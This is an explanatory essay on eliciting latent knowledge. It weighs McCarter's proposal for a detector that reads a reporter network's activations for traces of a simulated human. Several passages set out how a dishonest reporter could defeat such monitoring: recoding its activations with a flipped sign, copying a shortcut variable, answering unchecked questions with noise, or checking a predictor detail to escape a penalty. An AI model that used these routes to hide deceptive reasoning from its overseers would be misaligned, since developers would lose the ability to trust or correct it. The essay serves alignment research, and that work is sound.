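# Whether a deceptive model can hide a running simulation from a detector that reads its activations

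## The reporter, the human simulator and the detector

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. They worried that a model trained on human judgments may learn to output what a person would believe instead of what its own internal state implies. Such a model answers correctly as long as people's beliefs are correct, so nobody looking at its answers would notice anything wrong until people believed something false.

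In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for solutions, which drew 197 proposals according to its *ELK prize results*. One entrant, Calvin McCarter, proposed a *detector*, a second model that searches the first model's internal numbers for signs of a simulated human while the first model runs. McCarter argued that a simulation would be harder to hide in those numbers than in the model's answers. Judging that argument requires knowing what the simulation is, why training might produce it, and what a detector could read inside a running network.

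### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow what the machinery does. An AI system runs the vault. Its *predictor* takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the vault carried out those actions. People rate samples of this predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

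The camera can be fooled. Suppose one sequence of actions keeps the diamond safe, while another lets a thief put a screen in front of the lens, play a film of the diamond on it, and take the real one. Both sequences produce the same footage, so they get the same rating. More cameras would make the footage harder to fake, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because people would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

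But the predictor must have represented the screen somehow, or it could not have forecast what the camera would show afterwards. In this sense it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally. Their main informal test is whether some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and whether the model's forecasts are accurate because of that feature. They also consider only questions with clear answers. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake has clearly taken it, but it is less clear whether someone who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years has done so, and they exclude such cases.

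The developers add a *reporter*, an extra branch of the network that takes the predictor's internal state and a plain-language question and outputs an answer. They can train it only on questions for which they have reliable answers. Christiano and colleagues imagine training data from a vault that a weak AI operates, where people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is obvious on screen. The developers hope that a reporter that answers all these easy questions correctly will also be right about the hard ones.

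### Two reporters with the same training record

To show precisely how that hope might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for how likely each variable's values are given the values of the variables that point to it. Given the values of the observed variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the others.

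The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". A *direct translator* searches the predictor's positions for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state, runs the human's inference on them, and outputs what a person who had seen that footage would conclude.

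| Situation | Diamond | Viewer's belief | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | There | There | Yes | Yes |
| Training: clumsy, visible theft | Gone | Gone | No | No |
| Later: theft behind faked footage | Gone | There | No | Yes |

The last row is a *conflict question*, one where the truth and the human's belief differ. The training data contains no such questions, so both reporters have the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If the people labelling the data make mistakes, the human simulator copies those mistakes and ends up with the lower loss.

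Better labels help less than one would expect, because the human a reporter simulates can be far better informed than any actual viewer. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, while the operator supplies the labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits number 9 while the viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the viewer would answer incorrectly. A reporter that simulates a tireless person checking for all hundred flaws would answer correctly, but it would still fail on an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

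Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about this difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe training with a causal diagram in which one node stands for the reward. In their running example, a model answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram can't have an arrow from sunshine to the reward. They prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct, because a model that reproduces the evaluator's verdict does as well as an honest one. Training might still produce honest models often, for reasons to do with how networks happen to learn, but the theorem gives no estimate of how often.

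### Weights, activations and probes

If we cannot tell the two reporters apart by their behaviour, the remaining evidence is inside them. A neural network's *weights* are set by training and stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate results it computes for each input.

A toy reporter with two layers makes the difference concrete. Let f be 1 if the forecast footage convincingly shows the diamond, and 0 if not. Let t be 1 if the predictor's state includes tampering with the camera, and 0 if not. The first layer computes two activations:

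h₁ = max(0, f − t)

h₂ = max(0, f + t − 1)

The second layer computes y = h₁ + w·h₂, and the reporter outputs "yes" if y is above 0.5. The fixed numbers in these formulas (the 1s, the −1s and w) are the weights.

| Input | f, t | h₁, h₂ | y if w = 1 | y if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: diamond safe | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Training: open theft | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training: theft with clumsy tampering | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
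| Later: theft with convincing fake | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is a human simulator when w = 1, since y then always equals f, and a direct translator when w = 0. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in it would alter the error, and for w that amount is proportional to h₂. But h₂ is 0 on every training input, so w, which determines whether the reporter is honest or simulates a human, stays at its initial value.

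The answer is "yes" in both the top and bottom rows with w = 1, but the activations are (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations, can use such differences. Here a probe could compute s = 4h₂ − 2 and convert it to a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 0.88 for the convincing fake and 0.12 for everything else.

However, to learn the numbers 4 and −2, the probe needs labelled examples of convincing fakes, which people lack. A different first layer could also copy f and drop t. A reporter with that layer would give the same answers as the human simulator in the table, and no probe on its activations could find the tampering, because none of them would depend on it.

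Probes on language models work the same way, with thousands of activations in place of two. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) paired factual statements with an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then trained a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as above, to tell which instruction the model had received. The probe was trained on the activations at one layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. The last five tokens were left out so that the probe could not simply pick up whether the finished statement was true. The choice of layer also matters. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for deceptive answers did little better than chance in early layers and best in the middle ones.

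McCarter's detector is of the same kind and looks for a simulated human. Nobody appears to have a reliable version yet. Christiano, who has gone back to running ARC, wrote in *returning to arc* (2026) that there is no way to tell from a model's activations when it has failed. That is hard to dispute for failures that nobody has labelled examples of, but it is too strong as a general claim, because probes do detect some kinds of dishonesty in experiments.

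### Deception without a plan

Nothing so far requires a deceptive model. The toy reporter with w = 1 gives a false answer about the faked footage because of a single number that training never changed.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, sort deception by what causes it. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs to change what the other player believes. The researchers want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, which they call strategic. A human simulator may be no more strategic than the stick insect. Their own machine example of the stick insect's kind is an image generator that developers train until a second network cannot tell its pictures from real ones. The generator always "tricks" the second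 network without ever deciding to.

In ELK, a reporter is deceptive when its answers differ from what the model's state implies, whether or not there is a plan behind them. Smith and colleagues point out that reflexive and strategic deception may have little in common internally, so a detector that catches one could miss the other. Catching models that scheme would therefore not be enough to show that a detector can catch a human simulator, or vice versa.

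### One counterexample is enough

ARC judges proposals by an unusually strict standard. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, described the aim as finding training algorithms for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in serious misalignment. A single such story is enough to discard an algorithm, even if the events in it are unlikely. The ELK report presents this as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world together with a bad reporter that the strategy could produce there. The builder may answer that the world contradicts itself, and sometimes it does. Christiano threw out the first version of one of his own stories, in which a model simulates physics in full detail, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. (A revised version with a less detailed model survived.)

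The method's appeal is speed, since one failure story is easier to find than the facts about what networks learn in practice. An algorithm that works in every story also does not depend on guesses about future systems. An obvious objection is that the networks in these stories look nothing like real ones. Christiano grants this, but replies that a technique that fails on simple reasoning is unlikely to work on messy reasoning. That seems right if the goal is a guarantee, but it is much less informative about how a technique that fails in some imaginable world would do on the systems people actually build.

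The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine pessimistic assumptions about the world. Contest entrants had to find a strategy that works when all nine hold, or show that some of them are impossible or inconsistent. The most important assumption is that human simulation may be much simpler and faster than direct translation.

Penalising complexity may not favour a direct translator over a human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world and the translator seems to need only to look up the answer. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's size depends on the human's model, which stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator has to convert the predictor's concepts into the human's, and the gap between them has no obvious limit. For example, counting the people in a room is easy for a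 translator if the predictor's variables are solid bodies, harder if they are molecules, and harder again if they are fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is not very realistic, and that the difficulty cannot keep growing for ever in a world of finite complexity.

Even in the toy reporter, the effect of favouring simplicity depends on how simplicity is measured. With the first layer above as the starting point, a penalty on large weights would shrink w towards 0 and so favour the direct translator. But across all possible networks, the simplest one that fits the training data is a human simulator that just passes f through to the output. It needs two non-zero weights, while the direct translator needs three.

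The translator has a speed advantage because it can reuse the hard inference that the predictor has already done. The simulator is faster only if inference in the human's model is easy on the questions that come up in training. Very hard questions do not automatically change this, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as more hopeful for the builder than their earlier ones. They leave open the possibility of designing training questions on which simulation takes a lot of computation.

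A human's belief can also be settled before the truth is. For example, a robber might rig the camera first, then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a viewer is certain to think the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. If developers reward reporters for using as little of the predictor's computation as possible, a reporter that stops at the viewer's belief gets more reward than one that continues until the theft is decided.

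The Alignment Research Center relied on this assumption repeatedly when it responded to contest entries. Some contestants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer for two worlds with the same footage. The center replied with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the footage. This reporter's answers vary enough to earn the reward but are still not honest, and if simulation takes little computation, then simulation with a little added randomness does too.

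Nobody has measured whether simulation takes less computation than translation in a large network. ARC stipulates only that it could, by as large a margin as the breaker needs. Under those rules, a proposal that only makes simulation harder to hide still loses to the breaker, who can choose a world in which honest translation takes more computation than running the simulation and hiding it.

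## The proposal to penalise traces of a human simulation

Developers who want a direct translator and not a human simulator have to score reporters on something besides their answers. The Alignment Research Center advised contestants to add a loss term that depends on the model's structure, and Christiano and colleagues had already tried several such terms. Training then minimises the error on the trusted questions plus this penalty. Because the two reporters have the same error, training favours the one with the lower penalty.

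The theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out this approach, because it covers only training strategies that do not favour one model over another when both are equally capable. They include feedback from tools that interpret a network's internals among the ideas they would like others to test.

Earlier penalties measured properties such as the reporter's complexity and speed. McCarter proposed to penalise what the reporter's activations contain.

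### Two extra networks

McCarter's scheme adds two networks to the predictor and the reporter. The developers train one of them to take the predictor's state and a question about what a person believes, and to output the explanation that person would give for their answer. For the faked footage, the explanation might be that the diamond is safe because it is on its pedestal in every frame. McCarter called this network the Human Simulator, but *belief model* is a less confusing name, since nobody relies on it for the truth.

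Labels for the belief model are easy to get. The developers may have no way to find out whether the diamond is gone, but they can find out what people believe about it just by asking. So they can train the belief model even on convincing fakes that nobody has recognised as fakes.

The other network, the detector, uses the reporter's activations on an input to predict the belief model's activations on the same input. If it predicts them well, the reporter's activations contain much of what the belief model computes about the person. The developers then train the reporter both to answer correctly and to make the detector fail.

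In symbols, let r be the reporter's activations on an input, b the belief model's activations, and D(r) the detector's guess at b. The joint objective is

J = L_answer − λ · L_detect

L_answer is the reporter's average error on the trusted questions. L_detect is the detector's average error, for example the squared distance between D(r) and b, and λ sets how much that error counts. Training changes the reporter's weights to make J smaller and the detector's weights to make J larger, which the detector can do only by making L_detect smaller. The goal is a saddle point, where neither network can improve its own score by changing alone.

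*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) used an objective of this form for another purpose, which was to train a classifier on labelled examples from one source so that it would also work on unlabelled examples from another. A second classifier is trained to predict an example's source from the network's internal features, while the layers that produce those features are trained to increase its error. This source-prediction error is computed on examples from both sources, whereas the labelling error is computed only on the labelled ones.

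McCarter's scheme could use the same division. Unlike the answer term, the detector term doesn't need questions with trusted answers. It needs only inputs on which to run the networks, so the penalty can apply to conflict questions, where the answer term has no influence.

How large λ must be depends on how accurate the labels are. If they are all correct, any positive λ favours the direct translator, provided the detector's error is higher on the translator than on the human simulator. If some labels are wrong, the simulator has the lower answer error. Suppose that error is 0 for the simulator and 0.01 for the translator, while the detector's error is 0.2 on the simulator and 0.3 on the translator. J is then −0.2λ for the simulator and 0.01 − 0.3λ for the translator, so the translator has the lower J only if λ is above 0.1.

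### One training step

An example with a single activation shows what the objective does. Suppose b is +1 when a viewer would be confident about the footage and −1 when the viewer would be unsure, and each happens half the time. One of the reporter's activations has the value r = u·b and does not affect its answers. The detector's guess for b is k·r. At the start u = 0.5 and k = 1, so the guess is half of b and the squared error is 0.25.

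To take a step, the developers run all the networks on a batch of inputs, compute both errors, and work out how the detector's error would respond to a small change in each weight. The slope of the detector's error is 2(ku − 1)k = −1 with respect to u and 2(ku − 1)u = −0.5 with respect to k. The developers adjust the detector's weight k to reduce this error and the reporter's weight u to increase it. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, k rises to 1.05 and u falls to 0.4. The detector's guess is now 0.42b, and its error has risen to about 0.34.

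In a real network, r would usually affect the answers as well. The change in u would then combine a part that reduces the answer error with a reversed part that increases the detector's error. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* produces the reversal with a layer between the features and the second classifier. The layer passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the slopes by −1 on the way back, so ordinary training software can handle the rest.

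If u reaches 0, the trace is gone, and the detector can do no better than guess 0 every time, which gives an error of 1. But against the original detector, with k = 1, the reporter gets an even better score at u = −0.5. The trace is then as strong as it was at the start but has the opposite sign, so the detector's guesses all have the wrong sign and its error is 2.25. A new detector would learn k = −2 and predict b perfectly.

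Continued training does not fix this in the example. With very small steps, u² + k² stays constant, so the point (u, k) moves around a circle and u repeatedly passes through 0 without staying there.

### Why the penalty falls on internal state

In a simpler scheme, the developers would test the reporter's performance by asking it what a viewer would believe, and penalise it for good predictions. McCarter objected that a reporter "could pretend to be bad" at this. The reporter would not need to intend to deceive, because the penalty would favour any reporter that runs a simulation to answer ordinary questions but outputs nonsense when asked about viewers.

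Christiano and colleagues ran into similar trouble with a different penalty they considered, on reporters that work with many predictors. A human simulator should keep working if developers swap in another predictor that represents the footage and the actions in the same way, but a direct translator relies on many details of its own predictor and would start to give gibberish.

However, a human simulator could check one random detail of the predictor before each answer, and output nonsense if the detail is not as expected. It would then work with only one predictor and escape the penalty. The check takes very little computation. The simulator also has to store a description of the predictor, but this takes little space if the predictor is simple to describe.

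McCarter expected a penalty on activations to be harder to escape. He argued that a reporter can easily hide what it knows when it answers, and that its weights may not look like those of a human simulator. But he thought it would be "more challenging to run a simulation while pretending not to" on real inputs. He had not fully analysed whether the scheme survives the known counterexamples or has weaknesses of its own, and he asked for feedback on both points.

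### Similar proposals in the contest

The Alignment Research Center described a family of entries based on training a reporter to be useless for predicting what people will believe. A human simulator must do a lot of computation similar to a person's, so developers could look for similarities between a reporter and a model known to predict people.

One way to look for traces of a human simulation is to give the reporter's activations to an auxiliary model that tries to predict human behaviour. McCarter's detector is a more demanding version, because it tries to predict the belief model's activations and not just the person's behaviour. This could help to distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates a human, because an honest reporter will often reach the same conclusion as a viewer but need not go through the same steps.

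Another way is to measure how much the developers must change a reporter before it predicts people well. For instance, they could adjust its weights and penalise it if a small adjustment is enough. But in the toy reporter from the vault example, changing the single weight w from 0 to 1 turns an honest reporter into a human simulator. So an honest reporter can also be a small adjustment away from predicting people well if it keeps the information needed to do so.

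ARC also mentioned looking for structural similarities between the reporter and an accurate predictor of human behaviour, but it did not say how. For example, developers might look for parts of the two networks that do the same job, but they would first need a way to recognise such parts.

All these approaches must define predicting people differently from answering well, or a correct answer to a trusted question would count as evidence of simulation. ARC suggested using either questions on which people are uncertain, which the training data leaves out, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty. A human simulator runs the viewer's inference to reach its answer, so it might well compute that a viewer would be 70% sure the diamond is there, which a direct translator doesn't need to do. McCarter's use of explanations could serve the same purpose.

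McCarter's entry received one of 24 honorable mentions, worth $1,000 each. The Alignment Research Center also awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for proposals that it thought got past every counterexample it had listed. Its counterexample to McCarter's family of proposals was a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. It also warned that its judgments were fuzzy and that failing to win a prize did not consistently reflect a proposal's value.

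### The argument in five premises

McCarter's argument needs all five of the following premises if the penalty is to produce an honest reporter.

1. Answering as people would requires running something like their inference on each input. Christiano and colleagues build this into their definition of the human simulator. But a reporter might get people's answers by a shortcut. The toy reporter that just copies f, for example, does none of the viewer's reasoning. The predictor may also have done the work already. To forecast the robber who steals only if nobody can notice, it has to work out what viewers would notice, and the reporter could simply copy the result. If the premise is false, a reporter can be thoroughly dishonest without running the inference that the detector looks for.

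2. What the reporter runs leaves state in its activations. Any computation in a network produces activations, so the doubt is about whether they contain the kind of state the detector needs. Two programs can arrive at the same belief through different intermediate steps. A simulation might also take place in layers that the detector does not read. If no suitable state is left, the reporter can run a simulation and the detector will have little or nothing to find.

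3. A detector that learns from those activations can read that state. If it cannot, its error stays near the maximum for every reporter, so the penalty favours none of them. Training then depends on the answers alone, and the developers may mistake the detector's failure for a sign of honesty. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the theoretical guarantee requires the source-guessing classifier to be able to express every rule that the label classifier can. By analogy, McCarter's detector should be at least as capable as the layers that turn the reporter's activations into answers. Otherwise those layers could use information that the detector misses.

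4. Under the penalty, the reporter loses the state and does not merely recode it. The reversed sign in the one-activation example is the simplest kind of recoding. If real reporters do something similar, the detector will fail at the end of training even though the simulation is still running. That would leave the developers worse off than if they had never trained against the detector, because they would have lost a working test and gained no honesty. They could avoid this risk by leaving out the penalty and using the detector only to inspect finished reporters, but then nothing in training would favour honest ones.

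5. A direct translator can pass the same test and stay accurate. People are right about most things, so a reporter that represents the truth also carries a good guess at what they believe. If viewers are right about the diamond 95% of the time, a detector that reads an honest reporter's correct conclusion can guess theirs with 95% accuracy. An honest reporter also has to represent some human concepts, or it could not answer in terms that people understand. If the detector does as well on direct translators as on human simulators, the penalty cannot tell them apart. Raising λ would then push the reporter to discard information it needs to answer correctly.

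## Whether traces of human belief mark a dishonest reporter

McCarter's detector can miss dishonest reporters if they can give people's answers without using people's reasoning (premise 1), and it can raise false alarms if honest reporters also contain traces of human belief (premise 5). Most ways of reducing one of these errors increase the other.

### Three ways to give people's answers

The human simulator that Christiano and colleagues first described works out a value for every variable in a person's model of the world. Exact inference in such a model would take far too much computation, so they later settled for a reporter that does the best inference it can. This doesn't specify how the reporter does the inference, and training scores only the answers, so the reporter can use any computation that reproduces them.

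Suppose a viewer checks whether the diamond is visible in every frame, whether the clock in the corner runs without a jump, and whether the diamond's shadow falls the right way. They believe the diamond is safe only if all three checks pass. A *full simulator* makes each check and combines the results. A *shortcut reporter* computes a single score for how normal the footage looks, here the number of checks that pass, and answers "yes" if the score is 3. A *copier*, like the toy reporter that passes f through, makes no checks and repeats a variable in the predictor's state that records whether the footage will look convincing.

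These reporters give the same answer to every question, but they leave different amounts of information for a detector to find. The table gives these amounts in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To keep the arithmetic simple, each check passes half the time, independently of the others.

| Reporter | What its activations contain | Information about the viewer's three checks |
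|---|---|---|
| Full simulator | The result of each check | 3 bits |
| Shortcut reporter | How many checks passed | 1.81 bits |
| Copier | Whether all of them passed | 0.54 bits |

On questions where viewers are right, an honest reporter that computed only the truth would leave the same 0.54 bits of information about viewers' beliefs as the copier, so no detector could tell the two apart by how much of that information it found.

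A copier needs a suitable variable to copy. The predictor probably has one for whether the footage will show a diamond, since it forecasts the footage. It is less likely to have one for a viewer's verdict on whether a guard took a bribe, which depends on many small clues. A reporter that gives people's answers to such questions would have to compute something closer to their reasoning, so premise 1 is more plausible for complicated questions. Unfortunately, the questions people can label confidently tend to be simple.

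Penalising computation, as Christiano and colleagues considered, could make this worse, because copiers and shortcut reporters compute less than full simulators. Developers who combined this penalty with McCarter's would favour the dishonest reporters that are hardest to detect.

### The belief model is one simulator among many

Even a reporter that reasons like a person may not match the detector's target. The detector tries to predict the activations of one belief model, but many other networks could predict people's beliefs equally well.

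For example, suppose the belief model stores the result of each of the three checks, while the reporter runs the checks in order and stops at the first failure. Both reach the viewer's belief by a recognisable version of the viewer's reasoning. But the reporter's activations contain only 1.75 bits about the belief model's three results, slightly less than the shortcut reporter's. A low score could therefore come from a real simulation that proceeds in a different order.

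The reporter may also simulate a different person, such as someone who tirelessly checks for every software flaw. When a thief exploits a flaw that ordinary viewers overlook, the belief model predicts "safe" and this reporter answers "tampered". The detector would then find little trace of ordinary viewers' beliefs in the reporter's conclusion, just as with an honest reporter, even though the reporter would still be simulating a human.

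Developers could train several belief models, with different starting weights and different groups of people, and penalise a reporter for resembling any of them. That should reduce misses, but each added model is another that an honest reporter might resemble by accident.

### Why accurate answers reveal beliefs

Honest reporters don't even need an accident, because they agree with people whenever people are right.

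To say how much this reveals, we need a measure of a detector's success. Accuracy is a poor choice when one belief is much more common than the other. If viewers think the diamond is safe 99% of the time, a detector that always says so is 99% accurate without looking at anything. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, used a better measure called *inference advantage*. For a single detector, it is how much more often the detector says "yes" when the hidden property is present than when it is absent:

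advantage = | P(detector says "yes" | property present) − P(detector says "yes" | property absent) |

The advantage of a class of detectors is the advantage of the best detector in it. A detector that always gives the same output has an advantage of 0. One that is always right has an advantage of 1, as does one that is always wrong, since reversing its output makes it perfect. Zhao, Tian and colleagues were studying privacy, where a person wants to share data that is useful for some task without revealing, say, their age. Their mathematics also applies here, with the truth in place of the task and the viewer's belief in place of the age.

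Suppose there are 2,000 questions about whether the diamond is there. Viewers believe it is there in 1,000 cases and gone in the other 1,000, and they are right 95% of the time in each group. A detector that guesses the viewer's belief by repeating an honest reporter's answer would output "there" in 950 of the first 1,000 cases and 50 of the others, so its advantage is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The viewer's belief has 1 bit of entropy, and the honest answer provides about 0.71 bits of information about it.

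Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, proved that activations which fully determine the truth carry at least as much information about the hidden property as the truth itself does. This is because the truth can be computed from those activations, and the computation cannot add information about the hidden property. A reporter that keeps only the truth reaches this minimum, so 0.71 bits is the lowest possible figure for a perfectly accurate reporter in the example.

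They also worked out how much of the truth can survive if the activations reveal nothing about the belief. The most that can survive is

H(truth) − Δ · H(belief)

Here H is the uncertainty in bits, which is 1 for both in the example. Δ is how often the diamond is there when viewers believe it is, minus how often it is there when they believe it is gone. In the example Δ is 0.9, so a reporter that conceals the belief completely can keep at most 0.1 bits of the truth. The following reporter achieves this limit.

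| Viewer's belief | Diamond | Cases | Output of a reporter that conceals the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| There | There | 950 | "There" in 50, "don't know" in 900 |
| There | Gone | 50 | "Gone" in all 50 |
| Gone | There | 50 | "There" in all 50 |
| Gone | Gone | 950 | "Gone" in 50, "don't know" in 900 |

Each output is equally common whichever belief the viewer holds, so the belief can't be inferred from the outputs. This reporter gives the true answer on every conflict question and withholds it on nearly all others. To identify the conflict questions, it must compute the viewer's belief in an earlier layer, where a detector that reads that layer could find it.

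Most reporters will fall between full accuracy and full concealment. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a bound that covers this range. Let E₁ be the reporter's error rate when viewers believe the diamond is there, and E₀ its error rate when they believe it is gone. Then

E₁ + E₀ ≥ Δ − advantage

where the advantage is that of the best possible detector. The proof compares how often the reporter says "there" in the two groups. When viewers believe the diamond is there, the true rate is 95%, and the reporter's rate can differ from that by at most E₁. When they believe it is gone, the true rate is 5%, and the reporter's rate can differ from that by at most E₀. The reporter's two rates can differ from each other by no more than the advantage, because otherwise a detector that repeated its answers would do better than the best one. Getting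 from 95% to 5% in these three steps requires E₁ + advantage + E₀ to be at least 0.9.

In the example, reducing the advantage from 0.9 to 0.5 would therefore force the reporter to get at least 20% of all answers wrong, and reducing it to 0 would raise that minimum to 45%. Zhao and Gordon saw the same trade-off in a network that predicted income from census records, where the two groups' combined error rose from 0.275 to 0.360 as training hid people's gender more thoroughly.

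Zhao, Tian and colleagues reached a similar bound with a different measure of how far apart the two groups are, the Jensen–Shannon distance d:

E₁ + E₀ ≥ ½ (d − √advantage)²

It holds as long as the advantage is no more than d². Their argument also goes from one group's true answers to the reporter's answers, then to the other group's true answers. In the example d² is 0.71, so at an advantage of 0 the combined error must be at least 0.36. This bound is correct but much weaker than Zhao and Gordon's, which gives 0.9.

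These results concern yes-or-no properties, but McCarter's detector predicts activations, which are continuous numbers, so squared error is a natural way to score it. Zhao, Dan and colleagues have a version for this case. If an accurate reporter represents some quantity exactly, and a viewer's estimate has correlation ρ with that quantity, then a detector can account for at least a share ρ² of the variation in the viewer's estimate. For example, if viewers' estimates of where the diamond is have a correlation of 0.9 with its real position, a detector reading an honest reporter that represents the position can account for at least 81% of the variation in those estimates.

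### What the penalty rewards

On trusted questions, viewers are right by design. Any accurate answer therefore reveals the viewer's belief completely, whether or not the reporter is honest, so these answers can't help the penalty distinguish honest reporters from dishonest ones. Any difference between their answers must come from conflict questions.

McCarter's penalty can include those, since it also applies to questions that the developers cannot check. Suppose the 2,000 questions above are all of this kind, and a detector again guesses the viewer's belief by repeating the reporter's answer. The detector is never wrong about a human simulator and is wrong 5% of the time about an honest reporter. Because the penalty rewards detector error, it favours honesty over simulation by 5 percentage points. But the detector is wrong 50% of the time about a reporter that answers at random, so the penalty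 favours random answers over honest ones by 45 percentage points.

The answer term doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the trusted questions. A reporter that can tell the two sets of questions apart gets its best score by answering the trusted ones correctly and producing noise on the rest. In the vault it probably could tell them apart, since a weak AI produced the trusted footage and a much stronger one runs the vault later. If it couldn't, noise would also lower its accuracy on the trusted questions, and with a moderate λ the reporter would still answer honestly.

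A human simulator leaves one trace that training cannot remove, because its final answer is the viewer's belief. A detector that reads the answer therefore has an advantage of 1, and every layer that the answer passes through must contain enough information to compute it. The penalty can remove only the steps that lead to the belief, and a full simulator without those steps is a copier. Training could then reduce the penalty a great deal without making any answer more honest.

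Developers could have the detector look only for the intermediate steps, not the conclusion. McCarter's use of explanations goes in this direction, and the approach should cause fewer false alarms. However, a direct translator also fills in the variables of the person's own model, and whenever the footage is genuine and the viewer has understood it, those variables have the same values as in a human simulator. So if the honest reporter represents shadows and clocks at all, the detector will find the viewer's beliefs about them there too.

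The problem is even bigger for a detector with unlimited computing power, which could work out what a viewer will believe from the first layer of any reporter, honest or not. The reporter's input includes the predicted footage, and the viewer's belief follows from that footage, so the detector could work it out by simulating the viewer.

### Questions on which people are unsure

The trade-off theorems support the Alignment Research Center's suggestion of testing on questions where people are unsure, or on their estimates of their own uncertainty. If the hidden property is independent of the truth, Δ is 0 and a reporter can be perfectly accurate while revealing nothing about that property. Whether people are unsure will depend somewhat on the truth, because thefts tend to produce odd footage, but the connection could be weak. Suppose viewers are unsure in 100 of 1,000 cases where the diamond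 is safe, and in 300 of 1,000 cases where thieves take it. An honest answer then gives a detector of unsureness an advantage of 0.31 and about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.9 and 0.71 bits for the belief itself, which greatly reduces false alarms.

The drawback is more misses. A full simulator may compute a viewer's confidence, but a copier does not, and neither does a shortcut reporter that has learned only to sort footage into two kinds. Training doesn't require them to learn more, because developers leave out the cases where people are unsure. So ARC's suggestion works best against the most elaborate simulators and does little against the simple ones.

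An honest reporter may also need to represent doubt. If the predictor cannot tell what is inside a closed box, an honest reporter should say so, and a viewer will usually be unsure too. The developers could avoid such questions only if they knew what the predictor knows, which is what they are trying to find out.

A detector scored by squared error can miss a trace of human belief. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) points out that training against an adversary can maximize the adversary's squared error without making the representation independent of the hidden property. Suppose the belief model has an activation that is +1 when a viewer is sure the diamond is there, −1 when the viewer is sure it is gone, and 0 when the viewer is unsure, with +1 and −1 equally common. A reporter might have an activation that records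 only whether the viewer is sure. The detector's best guess is 0 either way, so its squared error is the same as it would be without access to the reporter's activation. The detector would therefore miss that the reporter has recorded sureness, the property ARC suggested looking for. A detector that predicted sureness as a separate target would find it.

### What an honest reporter needs to know about people

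So far, the honest reporter's activations have revealed human beliefs only because those beliefs overlap with the truth. A good reporter might also represent human beliefs in order to give more useful answers. Suppose a viewer watching faked footage asks whether the diamond is there. "No" is honest, but the viewer may well conclude that the reporter is broken. "No, the picture on your screen is a recording" is much more useful, and to choose that answer the reporter has to represent what the viewer sees and believes as well as what is true. Its activations then contain the viewer's false belief on conflict questions, the same questions that had so far distinguished honest reporters from human simulators.

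ARC's own standard makes this more likely. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure only if the model understands the question. One sign of understanding they accept as sufficient is that the model can predict how humans would answer almost any hypothetical question. A system that passes this test contains a good model of people, whatever its reporter does with it.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) similarly describes a speaker as forming an intention to pass on information that will cause a listener to act. It defines a "belief" as any part of a model's state that has high mutual information with an agent's past observations. By that definition, any reporter whose activations contain the footage also contains the viewer's beliefs, so finding those beliefs would not help developers judge whether the reporter is honest.

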